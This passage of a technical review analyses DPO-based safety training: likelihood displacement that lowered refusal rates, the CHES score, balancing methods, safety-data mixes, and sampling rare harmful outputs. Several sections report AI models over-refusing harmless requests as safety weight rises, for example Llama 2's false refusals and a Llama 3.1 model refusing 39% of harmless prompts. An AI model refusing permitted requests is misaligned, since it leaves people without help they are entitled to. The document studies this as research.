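3. If only one answer was a refusal, it became the chosen one. If both were refusals, or neither was, a general-purpose reward model picked the better answer.
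4. The model trained on the pairs for one epoch, with beta at 0.1.

They did the same with Gemma 2B IT.

| Model | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after DPO | Average change in the chosen answers' log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% | −48.1 |
| Gemma 2B IT | 80.5% | 54.8% | −59.2 |

These results are for the training prompts, but refusal rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. IPO caused the same problem. Razin and colleagues used the largest learning rate that kept training stable, so a smaller one might have done less damage.

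For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. Such a pair can only teach the model which refusal the reward model scores higher. If Llama refused at its usual rate of 74.4% in these samples, at most about 9% of its pairs compared a refusal with a harmful answer, and at least a fifth compared two harmful answers. The comparison the training was meant to teach was therefore rare, even though every request in the dataset was unsafe.

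### How the chosen answer loses probability

Razin and colleagues call it likelihood displacement when the chosen answers' probability falls while the preference loss improves. They describe it as benign if the probability moves to answers that are just as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

The DPO gradient shows how this can happen. Let g₊ be the gradient of the chosen answer's log-probability and g₋ that of the rejected answer's. A small step of size η moves the parameters by ηβσ(−m) × (g₊ − g₋), which changes the two log-probabilities by approximately

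chosen: ηβσ(−m) × (g₊·g₊ − g₊·g₋)

rejected: ηβσ(−m) × (g₊·g₋ − g₋·g₋)

The gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers grows in proportion to the squared length of g₊ − g₋, so it can't shrink. But the chosen answer loses probability whenever g₊·g₋ is larger than g₊·g₊. Suppose g₊ has length 1, g₋ has length 1.2, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.9. Then g₊·g₋ is 1.08. Leaving out the common factor, the chosen answer's log-probability changes by −0.08 and the rejected answer's by −0.36, so the gap grows even though both fall. If the gradients were at right angles, the chosen answer's log-probability would rise by 1 and the rejected answer's would fall by 1.44.

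*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) calls this dependence "gradient entanglement." It finds that the probabilities are likely to rise or fall together when the two gradients have similar lengths and are positively correlated.

The earlier experiment by Razin and colleagues, which used a single prompt and one-word answers, also shows where the lost probability goes. The prompt asked whether the model would say a statement from a set on whether the ends justify the means. In one version, the chosen answer was "No" and the rejected one was "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 in OLMo-1B, an open research model, and from 0.65 to 0.44 in Gemma 2B. Early in OLMo's training, much of the lost probability went to "Yes".

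The explanation involves how a model picks its next token:

1. The model turns the prompt into a hidden vector. Each token in the vocabulary has an output vector, and the dot product of the two is the token's score. Higher scores mean higher probabilities.
2. DPO moves the hidden vector in the direction of "No" minus "Never".
3. The subtraction removes what the two output vectors have in common, which probably includes much of their negative meaning.
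4. Tokens whose vectors point in the remaining direction gain the most, whatever they mean.

Suppose each output vector has two numbers, one for negation and one for how natural the word is as a short reply. "No" is (1, 1), "Never" is (1, 0) and "Yes" is (−1, 2). "No" minus "Never" is (0, 1), so each unit step in that direction raises the score of "No" by 1 and the score of "Yes" by 2, and leaves the score of "Never" unchanged.

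| Steps | No | Never | Yes | DPO margin at beta 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.001 | 0.77 | 0.4 |

The margin grows at every step, and so the loss falls, while the model goes from answering "No" to answering "Yes". (The example leaves out changes to the output vectors themselves. Razin and colleagues prove that, for a single pair of one-token answers, those changes alone can't lower the chosen answer's probability.)

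In the real models, the shift to the opposite answer was often temporary. After five training steps, "Yes" was among the three tokens that had gained most in all eight of OLMo's stable runs, with an average gain of 0.40. By step 25, the token with the largest gain, 0.90, was a lower-case "no" with a space in front. In Gemma, forms of "yes" were among the top three in only a few of the ten runs, even at step 5. When Llama 3 8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", "Yes" lost probability mostly to other spellings of "yes". This experiment is good evidence that training on similar answers can produce the opposite answer, but weaker evidence that the shift would last.

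### The CHES score

A full answer has many tokens, and the model computes a hidden vector at each position. Let H₊ be the sum of these vectors over the chosen answer and H₋ the sum over the rejected one. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

CHES = H₊·H₋ − H₊·H₊

The first term measures how much the model's representations of the two answers overlap. When they overlap, lowering the rejected answer's probability also lowers the chosen answer's. The second term subtracts the chosen answer's overlap with itself, because that overlap raises the chosen answer's probability. The score therefore has the same form as the gradient condition above, and a higher score predicts more displacement.

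CHES simplifies the underlying theorem, in which each product of two hidden vectors has its own coefficient between −2 and 2. Razin and colleagues set every coefficient to 1 because, on average, over 69% were positive in the models and datasets they checked.

In a test of the CHES score, models were trained on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs from different parts of the CHES ranking. Chosen answers lost more probability in sets with higher scores, and gained probability in the lowest-scoring set. The number of edits needed to turn one answer in a pair into the other did not predict these losses.

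Length may explain part of this success. Nearly all products of hidden vectors are positive, so a long rejected answer raises the score, and the highest-scoring pairs tended to have long rejected answers. Razin and colleagues therefore replaced the sums with averages for the refusal experiment. If a chosen refusal has the average vector (3, 1) and a rejected refusal has (3, 0.8), the score is 9.8 − 10 = −0.2. If the rejected answer is harmful and has the average vector (1, −2), the score is 1 − 10 = −9.

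### Filtering the pairs or adding a supervised term

Razin and colleagues then repeated the refusal training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, about 18 pairs per model. Pairs with two refusals or two harmful answers tended to score higher than pairs with one of each, so filtering was more likely to keep the mixed pairs. They also tried keeping all the pairs and adding a supervised term to the loss. Both methods prevented the drop in refusals, and filtering increased the refusal rate more.

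A third remedy used answers that other models had written and people had labelled, with each pair comparing a refusal with a harmful answer. The table shows the average change in the chosen answers' log-probability.

| Training | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Gemma 2B IT |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | −48.1 | −59.2 |
| DPO, lowest 5% by CHES score | −27.7 | −45.7 |
| DPO with a supervised term | +28.6 | +20.2 |
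| DPO, human-labelled pairs | +24.9 | +54.6 |

Filtering raised the refusal rate even though the chosen answers still lost a lot of probability. Adding the supervised term fully reversed this loss but raised the refusal rate less. So a drop in the chosen answers' probability is not harmful in itself. After filtering, the lost probability presumably went to other refusals.

The filter also shortened the training. With 32 pairs in a batch, the 18 pairs it kept make a single update, while the full dataset makes about twelve, so a random 5% of the pairs would have been a useful control. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when more remained. The best evidence that the pairs themselves caused the harm is that training only on those with two refusals, or only on those with two non-refusals, lowered refusal rates as much as training on the full dataset.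 A developer may not need the CHES score to remove such pairs, because a judge model can identify those whose answers are of the same type.

The same remedies look worse for general chat training. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* tested them on Llama 3 8B with UltraFeedback, where DPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 9.4%. The rate fell to 8.1% when training kept only the 90% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, to 6.2% when it kept only the lowest-scoring half, and to 4.3% when a supervised term was added to DPO. This fits Razin and colleagues' view that displacement is often harmless in ordinary instruction training.

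Displacement doesn't always make a model less safe, either. In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) applied DPO to a range of open models using PKU-SafeRLHF, a large dataset of safety preferences. They tracked the chosen answers' probability in Gemma 2, and it fell markedly. Yet across the models, DPO was among the best methods at preventing harmful answers, though it also lowered answer quality and led to more refusals of harmless requests. Their own method, Suan, pulls the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected answers back towards the reference model's. It came close to DPO on safety without those drawbacks.

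### Why the implicit weight missed the harmful pairs

All the refusal pairs started with the same implicit weight of 0.5, so the weight was no higher for useful pairs than for harmful ones. Later in training, the harmful pairs may have had higher weights. In the example with gradient lengths of 1 and 1.2, a step on the pair with similar gradients widens the gap by 0.28, compared with 2.44 for the pair with gradients at right angles. The similar pair therefore keeps a low margin and a high weight for longer, and a method that boosts low-margin pairs would increase its weight further.

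The size of the gradient has the opposite effect. The length of g₊ − g₋ is about 0.53 for the similar pair and 1.56 for the mixed pair. But if 70 of every 100 pairs are similar and nine are mixed, the total pull at equal weights is about 37 for the similar pairs and 14 for the mixed ones. The similar pairs can therefore dominate because there are more of them, even though their gradients are smaller. Whether their pull helps or harms depends on its direction, which can't be determined from the weight or the size of the gradient.

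Pairs also affect one another. Refusals use much the same words whatever the request, so the refusal rejected for one prompt may closely resemble the one chosen for another. Razin and colleagues show that adding pairs can increase displacement, most obviously when one prompt's chosen answer is another's rejected answer. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a similar effect, in which gradients from one pair affect related answers in other pairs.

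A few pairs can influence training far out of proportion to their number. A 2024 study found that corrupting a small set of influential pairs did as much damage as corrupting several times as many randomly chosen ones.

### Imbalance between the two answers in a pair

Several recent methods are designed to correct an "imbalance" in DPO between the chosen and rejected answers to the same prompt. This imbalance is separate from how many pairs of each kind a dataset contains. In the earlier dataset of 990 common pairs and 10 rare ones, correcting it within every pair would still leave the rare pairs outnumbered 99 to one.

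Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaDPO*, give an example in which the model assigns a probability of 0.10 to the chosen answer and 0.02 to the rejected one. The slope of the DPO loss with respect to an answer's probability is inversely proportional to that probability, so it is five times as steep for the rejected answer. They conclude that DPO mainly suppresses bad answers and does too little to promote good ones. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) derive the same ratio in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* and attribute several of DPO's weaknesses to it.

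But the ratio depends on whether changes are measured in probability or log-probability. As Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues acknowledge, DPO pushes equally hard on the two log-probabilities. If training raises the chosen answer's log-probability by 0.1 and lowers the rejected answer's by 0.1, the chosen answer gains about 0.0105 in probability and the rejected answer loses about 0.0019, so the chosen answer's probability changes more than five times as much. The analysis by Ma and colleagues also assumes that the gradients of different answers' scores are nearly at right angles, which leaves out the kind of similarity that caused the trouble in the refusal experiment.

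AdaDPO multiplies the chosen answer's term in the margin by the ratio of the two probabilities, which is 5 in the example. In the version tested, the ratio is an average per token, adjusted for the reference model and capped at 2. On AlpacaEval 2, the best length-adjusted win rate for Llama 3 8B Instruct was 48.3% with AdaDPO and 46.4% with DPO, a gap about the size of the standard error. AdaDPO's better results at 13 of 16 combinations of learning rate and beta are more convincing. On Arena-Hard, DPO was slightly ahead. In a separate test, raising the cap from 2 to 10, which brings training closer to the balance the theory calls for, lowered the win rate from 44.2% to 34.9%.

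Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues treat displacement as a separate problem and do not test safety. Giving the chosen answer more weight could reduce displacement but could also have a side effect. The table uses the earlier example, with gradient lengths of 1 and 1.2 and a cosine of 0.9.

| Relative weight on the chosen answer | Change in chosen log-probability | Change in rejected log-probability |
|---|---|---|
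| 1 (DPO) | −0.08 | −0.36 |
| 1.2 | +0.12 | −0.14 |
| 2 | +0.92 | +0.72 |

At a weight of 2, the rejected answer also becomes more likely. At a weight of 1.2, the ratio of the rejected gradient's length to the chosen one's, the chosen answer becomes more likely and the rejected answer less likely. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* proposes setting the weight to this ratio as a general rule.

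In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) defined the imbalance differently and tested its effect on safety. They estimated how much seeing the prompt reduces the model's uncertainty as it writes an answer, and treated this as a measure of how well the model understands the answer. They split 20,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF into two halves, one where the two answers differed little on this measure and one where they differed a lot, and trained models on each half with ordinary DPO.

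The more balanced half gave slightly better results. With Mistral 7B, it improved safety by 1.28 points on StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, and by 4 points on the unsafe prompts in XSTest. Each of those XSTest prompts is worth half a point, so 4 points is about eight prompts. The less balanced half produced larger margins, so here too a larger margin did not mean a safer model.

The B-DPO method keeps all the pairs and gives less weight to whichever answer scores higher on a measure of how well the model understands it. If the chosen answer scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, their weights are about 0.52 and 1.48. A scaling factor then restores the pair's original DPO weight, σ(−m), so the method changes only the balance between the two answers. The table shows safety scores for Qwen2 7B Instruct.

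| Training | StrongReject | XSTest, unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 82.5% |
| DPO | 84.0% | 81.5% |
| DPO with balancing weights only | 85.3% | 82.5% |
| DPO with the scaling factor only | 86.6% | 83.0% |
| B-DPO | 92.0% | 84.5% |

The balancing weights alone added 1.3 points on StrongReject, and most of the improvement appeared only when they were combined with the scaling factor. B-DPO also beat DPO on StrongReject with Mistral 7B (73.5% against 70.3%) and Vicuna 7B (85.6% against 78.9%). But Zhao, Wang and colleagues used only the unsafe prompts from XSTest and left out the harmless ones that sound dangerous, so some of the higher safety scores could come from models refusing harmless requests too.

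## How many safety comparisons a training mix needs

Developers usually mix safety data into a much larger body of general data, and seldom train a model only on unsafe requests, the approach used in the failed refusal experiment. They have to decide how much safety data to include. That decision can change the safety data's share of the mix, the number of distinct safety examples, and how varied those examples are.

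### Safety data in Llama 2

Meta's *Llama 2* paper (2023) describes safety as a long-tail problem, in which the difficulty comes from a small number of very specific cases. While developing the Llama 2 chat models, Meta tested different amounts of safety data by adding 0, 1, 10, 25, 50 or 100% of about 100,000 safety samples to a fixed set of about 900,000 helpfulness samples. The full safety set made up 10% of the mix, and the smallest amount above zero made up about 0.1%.

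The paper places this test in the RLHF stage, but it cites the recipe for supervised fine-tuning, which the researchers applied to the pretrained model for two epochs. So the test probably varied example answers, not preference pairs.

The researchers scored each model's answers with their own reward models. As they added safety data, the average safety score rose markedly and very low scores gradually disappeared. Average helpfulness stayed about the same, perhaps because there was already so much helpfulness data. The loss of very low scores matters more than the higher average, which can also come from slight improvements to answers that were already safe. But the share and number of safety samples rose together, and their variety probably did too, so the test can't separate the effects of the three.

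### Choosing safety pairs for variety

Zhang, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *DOG-DPO*, tested how few safety pairs DPO needs if someone chooses them well. They pooled five safety datasets with 259,000 pairs in total and selected 10,000 or 30,000 of them:

1. For each pair, they averaged the untrained model's hidden vectors over each answer and subtracted the rejected answer's average from the chosen one's.
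2. They found the main directions of these difference vectors in the largest dataset, then any additional directions in the other four.
3. They scored each pair by how strongly it pointed along those directions.
4. They added pairs one at a time, favouring those with high scores that differed from the pairs already selected.

The last step uses the determinant of a similarity matrix. For two pairs with scores q₁ and q₂ and similarity k, the determinant is q₁²q₂²(1 − k²). It is zero if the pairs are duplicates (k = 1) and largest if they are unrelated (k = 0).

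The table shows the percentage of attacks that the trained models resisted, averaged over four benchmarks.

| Training pairs | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6 | 61.6 |
| 10,000 at random | 81.0 | 67.9 |
| 10,000 by score only | 90.8 | 72.7 |
| 10,000 by score and variety | 95.6 | 76.5 |
| 30,000 at random | 81.1 | 69.2 |
| 30,000 by score only | 96.1 | 76.9 |
| 30,000 by score and variety | 96.6 | 77.3 |
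| All 259,000 | 97.7 | 74.4 |

Training Llama on the best 30,000 pairs, 11.6% of the pool, gave 95% of the improvement from the full dataset. Training it on 30,000 random pairs gave only 28%, hardly more than 10,000 random pairs did. With Gemma, the selected pairs worked better than the full dataset.

Variety explains only part of the improvement. At 10,000 pairs, the variety rule added about four to five points over selecting by score alone, but at 30,000 it added less than one. Variety seems to matter most when only a few pairs can be included. Two other results suggest that variety has a larger effect. A simple clustering method that didn't use these scores reached 90.7% on Llama with 10,000 pairs. And when Zhang and colleagues changed their rule to select pairs by score alone, attacks from the WildJailbreak benchmark succeeded 25.5% of the time, up from 10.5%.

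Every pair in the pool came from a safety dataset, so 11.6% is not a recommended share for a general training mix.

### When DPO leaves the answers unchanged

A large number of safety pairs doesn't guarantee safer answers. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) reports three failed attempts to make small Brazilian Portuguese models refuse harmful requests with DPO. One attempt paired a good refusal with the harmful answer the model had actually given. Training accuracy came close to 100% and the margin reached 1.03, but the model refused none of 16 held-out harmful requests.

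Menezes and colleagues call this margin perfect, although DPO margins have no maximum. With beta at 0.1, a margin of 1.03 means that training made the refusal about 30,000 times more probable relative to the harmful answer. If the model originally favoured the harmful answer by more than that, it still ranks the harmful answer higher. The chosen refusals did become more probable, unlike in the Llama 3 failure, where the chosen answers became less probable. Menezes and colleagues attribute their model's failure to DPO comparing two complete answers, when in normal use the first token largely decides whether the model refuses. Their model tended strongly to begin by complying.

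Another attempt, which used about 28,400 pairs of harmless and harmful answers from an outside dataset, also failed. Supervised fine-tuning of the same starting model on 1,539 refusals, mixed with helpful and general examples, succeeded, so the training method mattered far more here than the number of examples. The final model refused 97.2% of 218 held-out harmful requests.

### Safety training followed by helpfulness training

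Developers can also train on safety first and helpfulness second. The second stage then contains no safety pairs, and it might undo the safety training. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) tested this with DPO on four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The models acted as agents in 144 simulated tasks, half for training and half for testing. In one task, a user asks for a larger dose of a patient's medicine, and a safe agent checks the medical records before changing anything.

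Plaut measured how much of the safety training survived as

(safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness training alone) / (safety after safety training alone − safety after helpfulness training alone)

The model trained on safety and then helpfulness had a safety score 84% of the way from the score with helpfulness training alone to the score with safety training alone. For example, if those two scores were 1 and 2, the model would score 1.84.

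This is encouraging, but the second stage used the safety-trained model as its reference, so beta limited how far the model could move from its safe behaviour. Also, most of the tasks were legitimate requests that the agent had to carry out carefully, so the 84% shouldn't be applied to refusals. Plaut cites several earlier studies in which further training weakened chat models' refusals, sometimes even when the new data was harmless.

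### How filters decide which safety pairs survive

A mix may contain few safety pairs because filters removed them. *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes such filters for a family of Japanese language models. For each prompt, the model wrote four answers, a judge model scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a pair. The pair then had to pass three tests.

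| | Helpfulness pairs | Safety pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's scale | 1 to 10 | 1 to 5 |
| Best answer's score | Above 6 | Above 3 |
| Minimum gap between the answers | 2 | 1 |
| Maximum ratio of their lengths | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The required gap for safety pairs is one point on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with two points on a scale from 1 to 10 for other pairs. Relative to the scale, the safety gap is slightly larger, at 25% of the range rather than 22%. Requiring two points for safety pairs would have been much stricter, removing every safety pair whose answers differed by a single point.

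After filtering, 1,193 of the 8B model's 154,561 pairs were safety pairs, or 0.8%. The 32B model had 1,327 out of 144,131, or 0.9%.

The gap requirement favours requests that the model handles inconsistently. Suppose each answer is safe with probability p, and the judge gives safe answers a 5 and unsafe ones a 1. A pair survives only if the four answers include at least one of each kind, which has a probability of

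1 − p⁴ − (1 − p)⁴

The filter keeps a request 88% of the time when p, the model's chance of answering it safely, is 0.5, but only 4% of the time when p is 0.99. The figure is also 4% when p is 0.01, so the filter discards requests that the model nearly always gets wrong as often as those it nearly always gets right. Adding a safe answer from another source to the requests that the model nearly always gets wrong would keep them in training.

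The length limit can remove very clear safety comparisons. A 40-token refusal and a 400-token set of dangerous instructions have a length ratio of 10, so the pair would be dropped. The limit is still useful because many such pairs could teach the model that short answers are better.

In supervised fine-tuning, Liu and colleagues repeated a small safety dataset 16 times, but it supplied only about 0.2% of the training tokens. They don't compare models trained with and without the repetition or the filters, so the effect of these choices on safety is unknown.

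### SafeDPO's margin and oversampling

Developers can also change how much each safety pair counts. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, use data in which people have marked one answer as more helpful and labelled each answer as safe or unsafe. If the more helpful answer is unsafe and the other is safe, they swap the two, so that the safe answer becomes the chosen one. For every pair with a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one, the loss is then

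−log σ(m − Δ)

where m is the usual DPO margin and Δ (delta) is an additional safety margin. Other pairs keep the ordinary DPO loss. The implicit weight on a safety pair becomes σ(Δ − m), the same curve as in SimPO but only for these pairs.

At the start of training, m is 0 and a pair's weight is σ(Δ), which is 0.73 for a Δ of 1 and 0.99 for a Δ of 5. The weight can never exceed 1, so the safety margin can at most double the starting weight of 0.5 that a pair has without a margin. The margin has a larger effect later, because it keeps the weight high for longer. At m = 3, an ordinary pair's weight has dropped to 0.05, while a safety pair with a Δ of 5 still has a weight of 0.88.

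By contrast, oversampling safety pairs so that each appears ten times multiplies their influence by ten throughout training, as does multiplying their loss by ten. The table shows both methods applied to the earlier dataset of 990 common pairs and 10 rare ones. The rare pairs are now safety pairs, and all gradients are the same size.

| Margin of all pairs | Safety share, plain DPO | Safety share, Δ = 5 | Safety share, ten copies |
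|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 3 | 1% | 15.8% | 9.2% |
| 5 | 1% | 43% | 9.2% |

The safety margin gives these pairs more weight than tenfold oversampling only once m exceeds about 2.3, which many short runs won't reach. If a run is just long enough for a single ordinary pair to reach a margin of 0.5, the growth formula predicts that one of these pairs will reach 1.1 with a Δ of 5 and 2.3 with ten copies. If the run is long enough for the ordinary pair to reach 3, the formula predicts 7.7 with the safety margin and 5.4 with ten copies.

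Swapping the answers can matter more than either. A pair that favours an unsafe answer pulls the model in the wrong direction with a starting weight of 0.5. Swapping its answers applies the same weight in the right direction, for a total change of 1. The safety margin can then add at most another 0.5.

In *BSO*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) show that the SafeDPO loss follows from subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward of every unsafe answer. In their derivation, Δ is the size of that penalty. They see the upper limit on the weight as a weakness and propose a loss without that limit.

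### The cost of too much weight

The main drawback of giving safety data too much influence is over-refusal, where the model also turns down harmless requests. In Llama 2, false refusals became more common as the researchers added safety data. With all the safety data, the model wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary prompts, but a much higher share of 210 harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. An ordinary helpfulness test can therefore miss most over-refusal.

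Menezes and colleagues measured the effect of the mix more directly by varying the amount of general data while keeping the 1,539 refusals and 280 examples of helpful answers fixed. The share of refusals in the table is calculated from those numbers.

| General data | Refusals' share of the mix | Harmful requests refused (of 16) | Harmless requests refused (of 34) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 16 | 11 |
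| 30% | 59% | 16 | 5 |
| 40% | 51% | 15 | 3 |
| 50% | 42% | 14 | 2 |
| 60% | 34% | 15 | 4 |

Cutting the refusals' share from 76% to 51% greatly reduced over-refusal and eliminated at most one correct refusal. The differences among the last three rows are too small to mean much, especially since each mix was used for only one training run. The mixes also contained far more refusals than a typical preference dataset, so the table doesn't show what would happen if refusals made up about 1% of the mix.

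The problem can arise by accident, as it did in an earlier version of the same model. When Menezes and colleagues increased the number of harmful prompts from 50 to 465 without adding general data, the model refused 17 of the 34 harmless requests. More general data reduced this to eight, and more examples of helpful answers, especially to people in a crisis, reduced it to four. Developers who oversample refusals should probably also oversample harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones.

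Filtering by difficulty can also cause over-refusal. Zhang and colleagues applied Selective DPO, which drops the pairs with the highest held-out loss, to their safety pool. The resulting Llama 3.1 8B model resisted nearly every attack but refused 39% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts. The dropped pairs may have included the ones that teach a model to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones that sound similar, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test this.

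SafeDPO has a similar cost. In their conference slides, Kim and colleagues report nearly perfect safety "at the cost of conservativeness".

Nguyen and colleagues designed a loss that gives safety pairs extra weight, and used Qwen 2.5 0.5B to test how far they could raise it. A penalty of 30 gave the best balance between safety and helpfulness. At 40 or more, the answers became less helpful and no safer. A second setting, λ (lambda), controls how steeply the weight rises. It worked best at 0.2, and at 0.6 and above both safety and helpfulness fell sharply. These settings are hard to interpret because, with a penalty of 30 and a λ of 0.2, the formula gives a safety pair about two quadrillion times the starting weight of an ordinary pair. Gradient clipping or the optimiser's rescaling presumably limited the actual updates.

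More safety doesn't always mean less helpfulness, though the two were negatively correlated across all the training setups in Plaut's experiments (R² = 0.77). Training on both at once followed the same trend, even though some agents in the training data had scored well on both. But Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, got a better result with a Llama 3 chat model.

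| Training | Harmless answers | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| DPO on safety | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| DPO on helpfulness | 30.0% | 68.3% |
| DPO on new pairs, one goal after the other | 99.8% | 39.6% |
| DPO on new pairs, both goals together | 99.5% | 54.4% |

For the last two rows, Huang and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt and paired the best safe answer with the worst unsafe one, or with the worst safe one if none were unsafe. Mixing the two goals gave almost the same safety as training on them in turn, and a helpfulness win rate 15 points higher. Plaut's line may therefore be specific to his tasks and training data.

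### Share, number or variety

Three of these experiments varied the amount or choice of safety data, but none of them separated all three factors.

| Experiment | Training | Share of the mix | Number of safety examples | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Llama 2* | Supervised | 0 to 10% | 0 to 100,000 | Not controlled |
| Menezes and colleagues | Supervised | Refusals 76% to 34% | Fixed | Fixed |
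| Zhang and colleagues | DPO | Safety data only | 10,000 to 259,000 | Varied |

The evidence is strongest for variety as a way to make a model resist attacks. A set of 10,000 well-chosen pairs did much better than 30,000 random ones, although part of this advantage came from the scores. The share of safety pairs in the mix has the clearest link to over-refusal. The number of distinct pairs matters mainly because it limits variety, since ten pairs can't cover fifty kinds of danger no matter how often they are repeated.

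A developer whose mix is 1% safety pairs should therefore probably start by covering more kinds of dangerous request. If the run is short, oversampling can then help those pairs affect the model before training ends. This judgement rests on indirect evidence, because none of these experiments varied the share of safety pairs in a DPO mix made up mostly of general pairs.

A controlled test could compare 1,000 distinct safety pairs, each repeated ten times, with 10,000 distinct pairs, so that both sets make up the same share of the mix. Each set would have a narrow version covering five kinds of harm and a broad one covering fifty. Repeating the experiment at shares of 1% and 10%, with the same total number of training steps, would separate the effects of the number of distinct pairs, the variety of harms and the share of the mix. The test would have to count refusals of requests involving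 kinds of harm missing from the training data and of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

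## Harmful outputs too rare to appear in the training data

Oversampling, explicit weights and safety margins all increase the influence of comparisons already in the dataset. If no pair covers a particular failure, these methods have no examples of it to emphasize, and the model can learn to avoid it only from other pairs. This gap is common because developers usually find bad answers by sampling from a model, and rare ones may never appear in the samples.

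### Why sampling misses rare failures

If an answer has probability p of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer among n samples is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Probability of the failure | Chance of seeing it in 1,000 samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance | Expected number in a billion queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.996% | 299 | 10 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | About 30,000 | 100,000 |
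| 1 in a million | 0.1% | About 3 million | 1,000 |

Preference datasets often use only a few answers per prompt. The preference data for LLM-jp-4 came from four sampled answers per prompt, and a failure with probability 1 in 10,000 has a 0.04% chance of being among them.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested how much harmful output a single sample per request can miss. They gave five safety-trained open models 313 plainly worded harmful requests and used a judge model to mark the answers. When Llama 3.1 8B answered each request once, choosing the most probable token at every step, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. After 10,000 random samples per request, 74.0% had received at least one harmful answer. For Olmo 3 7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

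Some of these may be the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests, even if every answer were safe. The Olmo result suggests the judge is more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's answers.

The chance of a harmful answer also depends on how a request is worded. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about 1 in a million, but it rose to 19% for the worst of 25 rewordings. A developer may therefore find more failures by varying the prompts than by sampling the same prompt thousands of times. Angell and colleagues can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and correcting for the difference.

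### Sampling bad answers on purpose

Reinforcement learning has a similar problem, even though the model keeps producing new answers. A reward model scores each answer, and training raises the answer's log-probability if the score is above average and lowers it if the score is below. Training directly lowers a bad answer's probability only when the model produces that answer, so the rarer the answer becomes, the fewer of these updates it gets.

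Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, propose a method called RePULSe. It trains a second language model, the proposal, to write low-reward answers that the main model could plausibly give. Ideally, the proposal would give each answer y a probability proportional to

p(y|x) × e^(−k × r(x, y))

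where p is the main model's probability, r is the reward and k controls how strongly the proposal favours low rewards. (The paper writes k as β, which is unrelated to DPO's beta.) Suppose a bad answer has a probability of 0.01% and a reward of −3, and all the other answers have a reward of 2. With k = 2, the ideal proposal would give the bad answer 69% of the time.

Each training step works as follows:

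1. The proposal writes several answers to each prompt, and the reward model scores them.
2. The algorithm gives each answer an importance weight, which is the expression above divided by the proposal's own probability for the answer. It then rescales the weights so that they add up to one.
3. An update moves the proposal closer to its ideal, which keeps changing as the main model learns.
4. The main model writes its own answers, and a standard reinforcement-learning term raises their average reward.
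5. A second term lowers the main model's log-probability for the proposal's answers, in proportion to their importance weights and a setting α.

The second term has no implicit weight that fades, so it could damage the model if it were too strong, as unlikelihood training can. Zhao and colleagues usually got the best results with α between 0.1 and 0.2. Higher values reduced the average reward too much.

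Zhao and colleagues compared RePULSe with two standard reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and RLOO, and with a version of RLOO that penalises very low rewards more heavily. Another baseline kept the importance weights but drew all the answers from the main model. They show that, in expectation, this baseline only transforms the reward. Like other forms of reweighting, it can't give weight to an answer that wasn't sampled. With five samples per prompt, a 1-in-10,000 answer is absent 99.95% of the time.

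### Average reward and rare bad answers

The first experiment was small enough to calculate the probability of a bad answer exactly. DistilGPT2, a very small language model, completed the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens, and an answer was bad if it contained a word from a list of mostly swear words. PPO and RLOO quickly reduced this probability but then made little further progress. RePULSe reduced it much further, with almost the same average reward.

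That average reward is a poor measure of the text's quality, because typical answers by the end were "member member" and "contributor contributor". When Zhao and colleagues added a strong penalty for drifting from the original model, sensible answers such as "world leader" returned. RePULSe still produced fewer bad answers than RLOO with a transformed reward, at a similar average return (reward minus the drift penalty).

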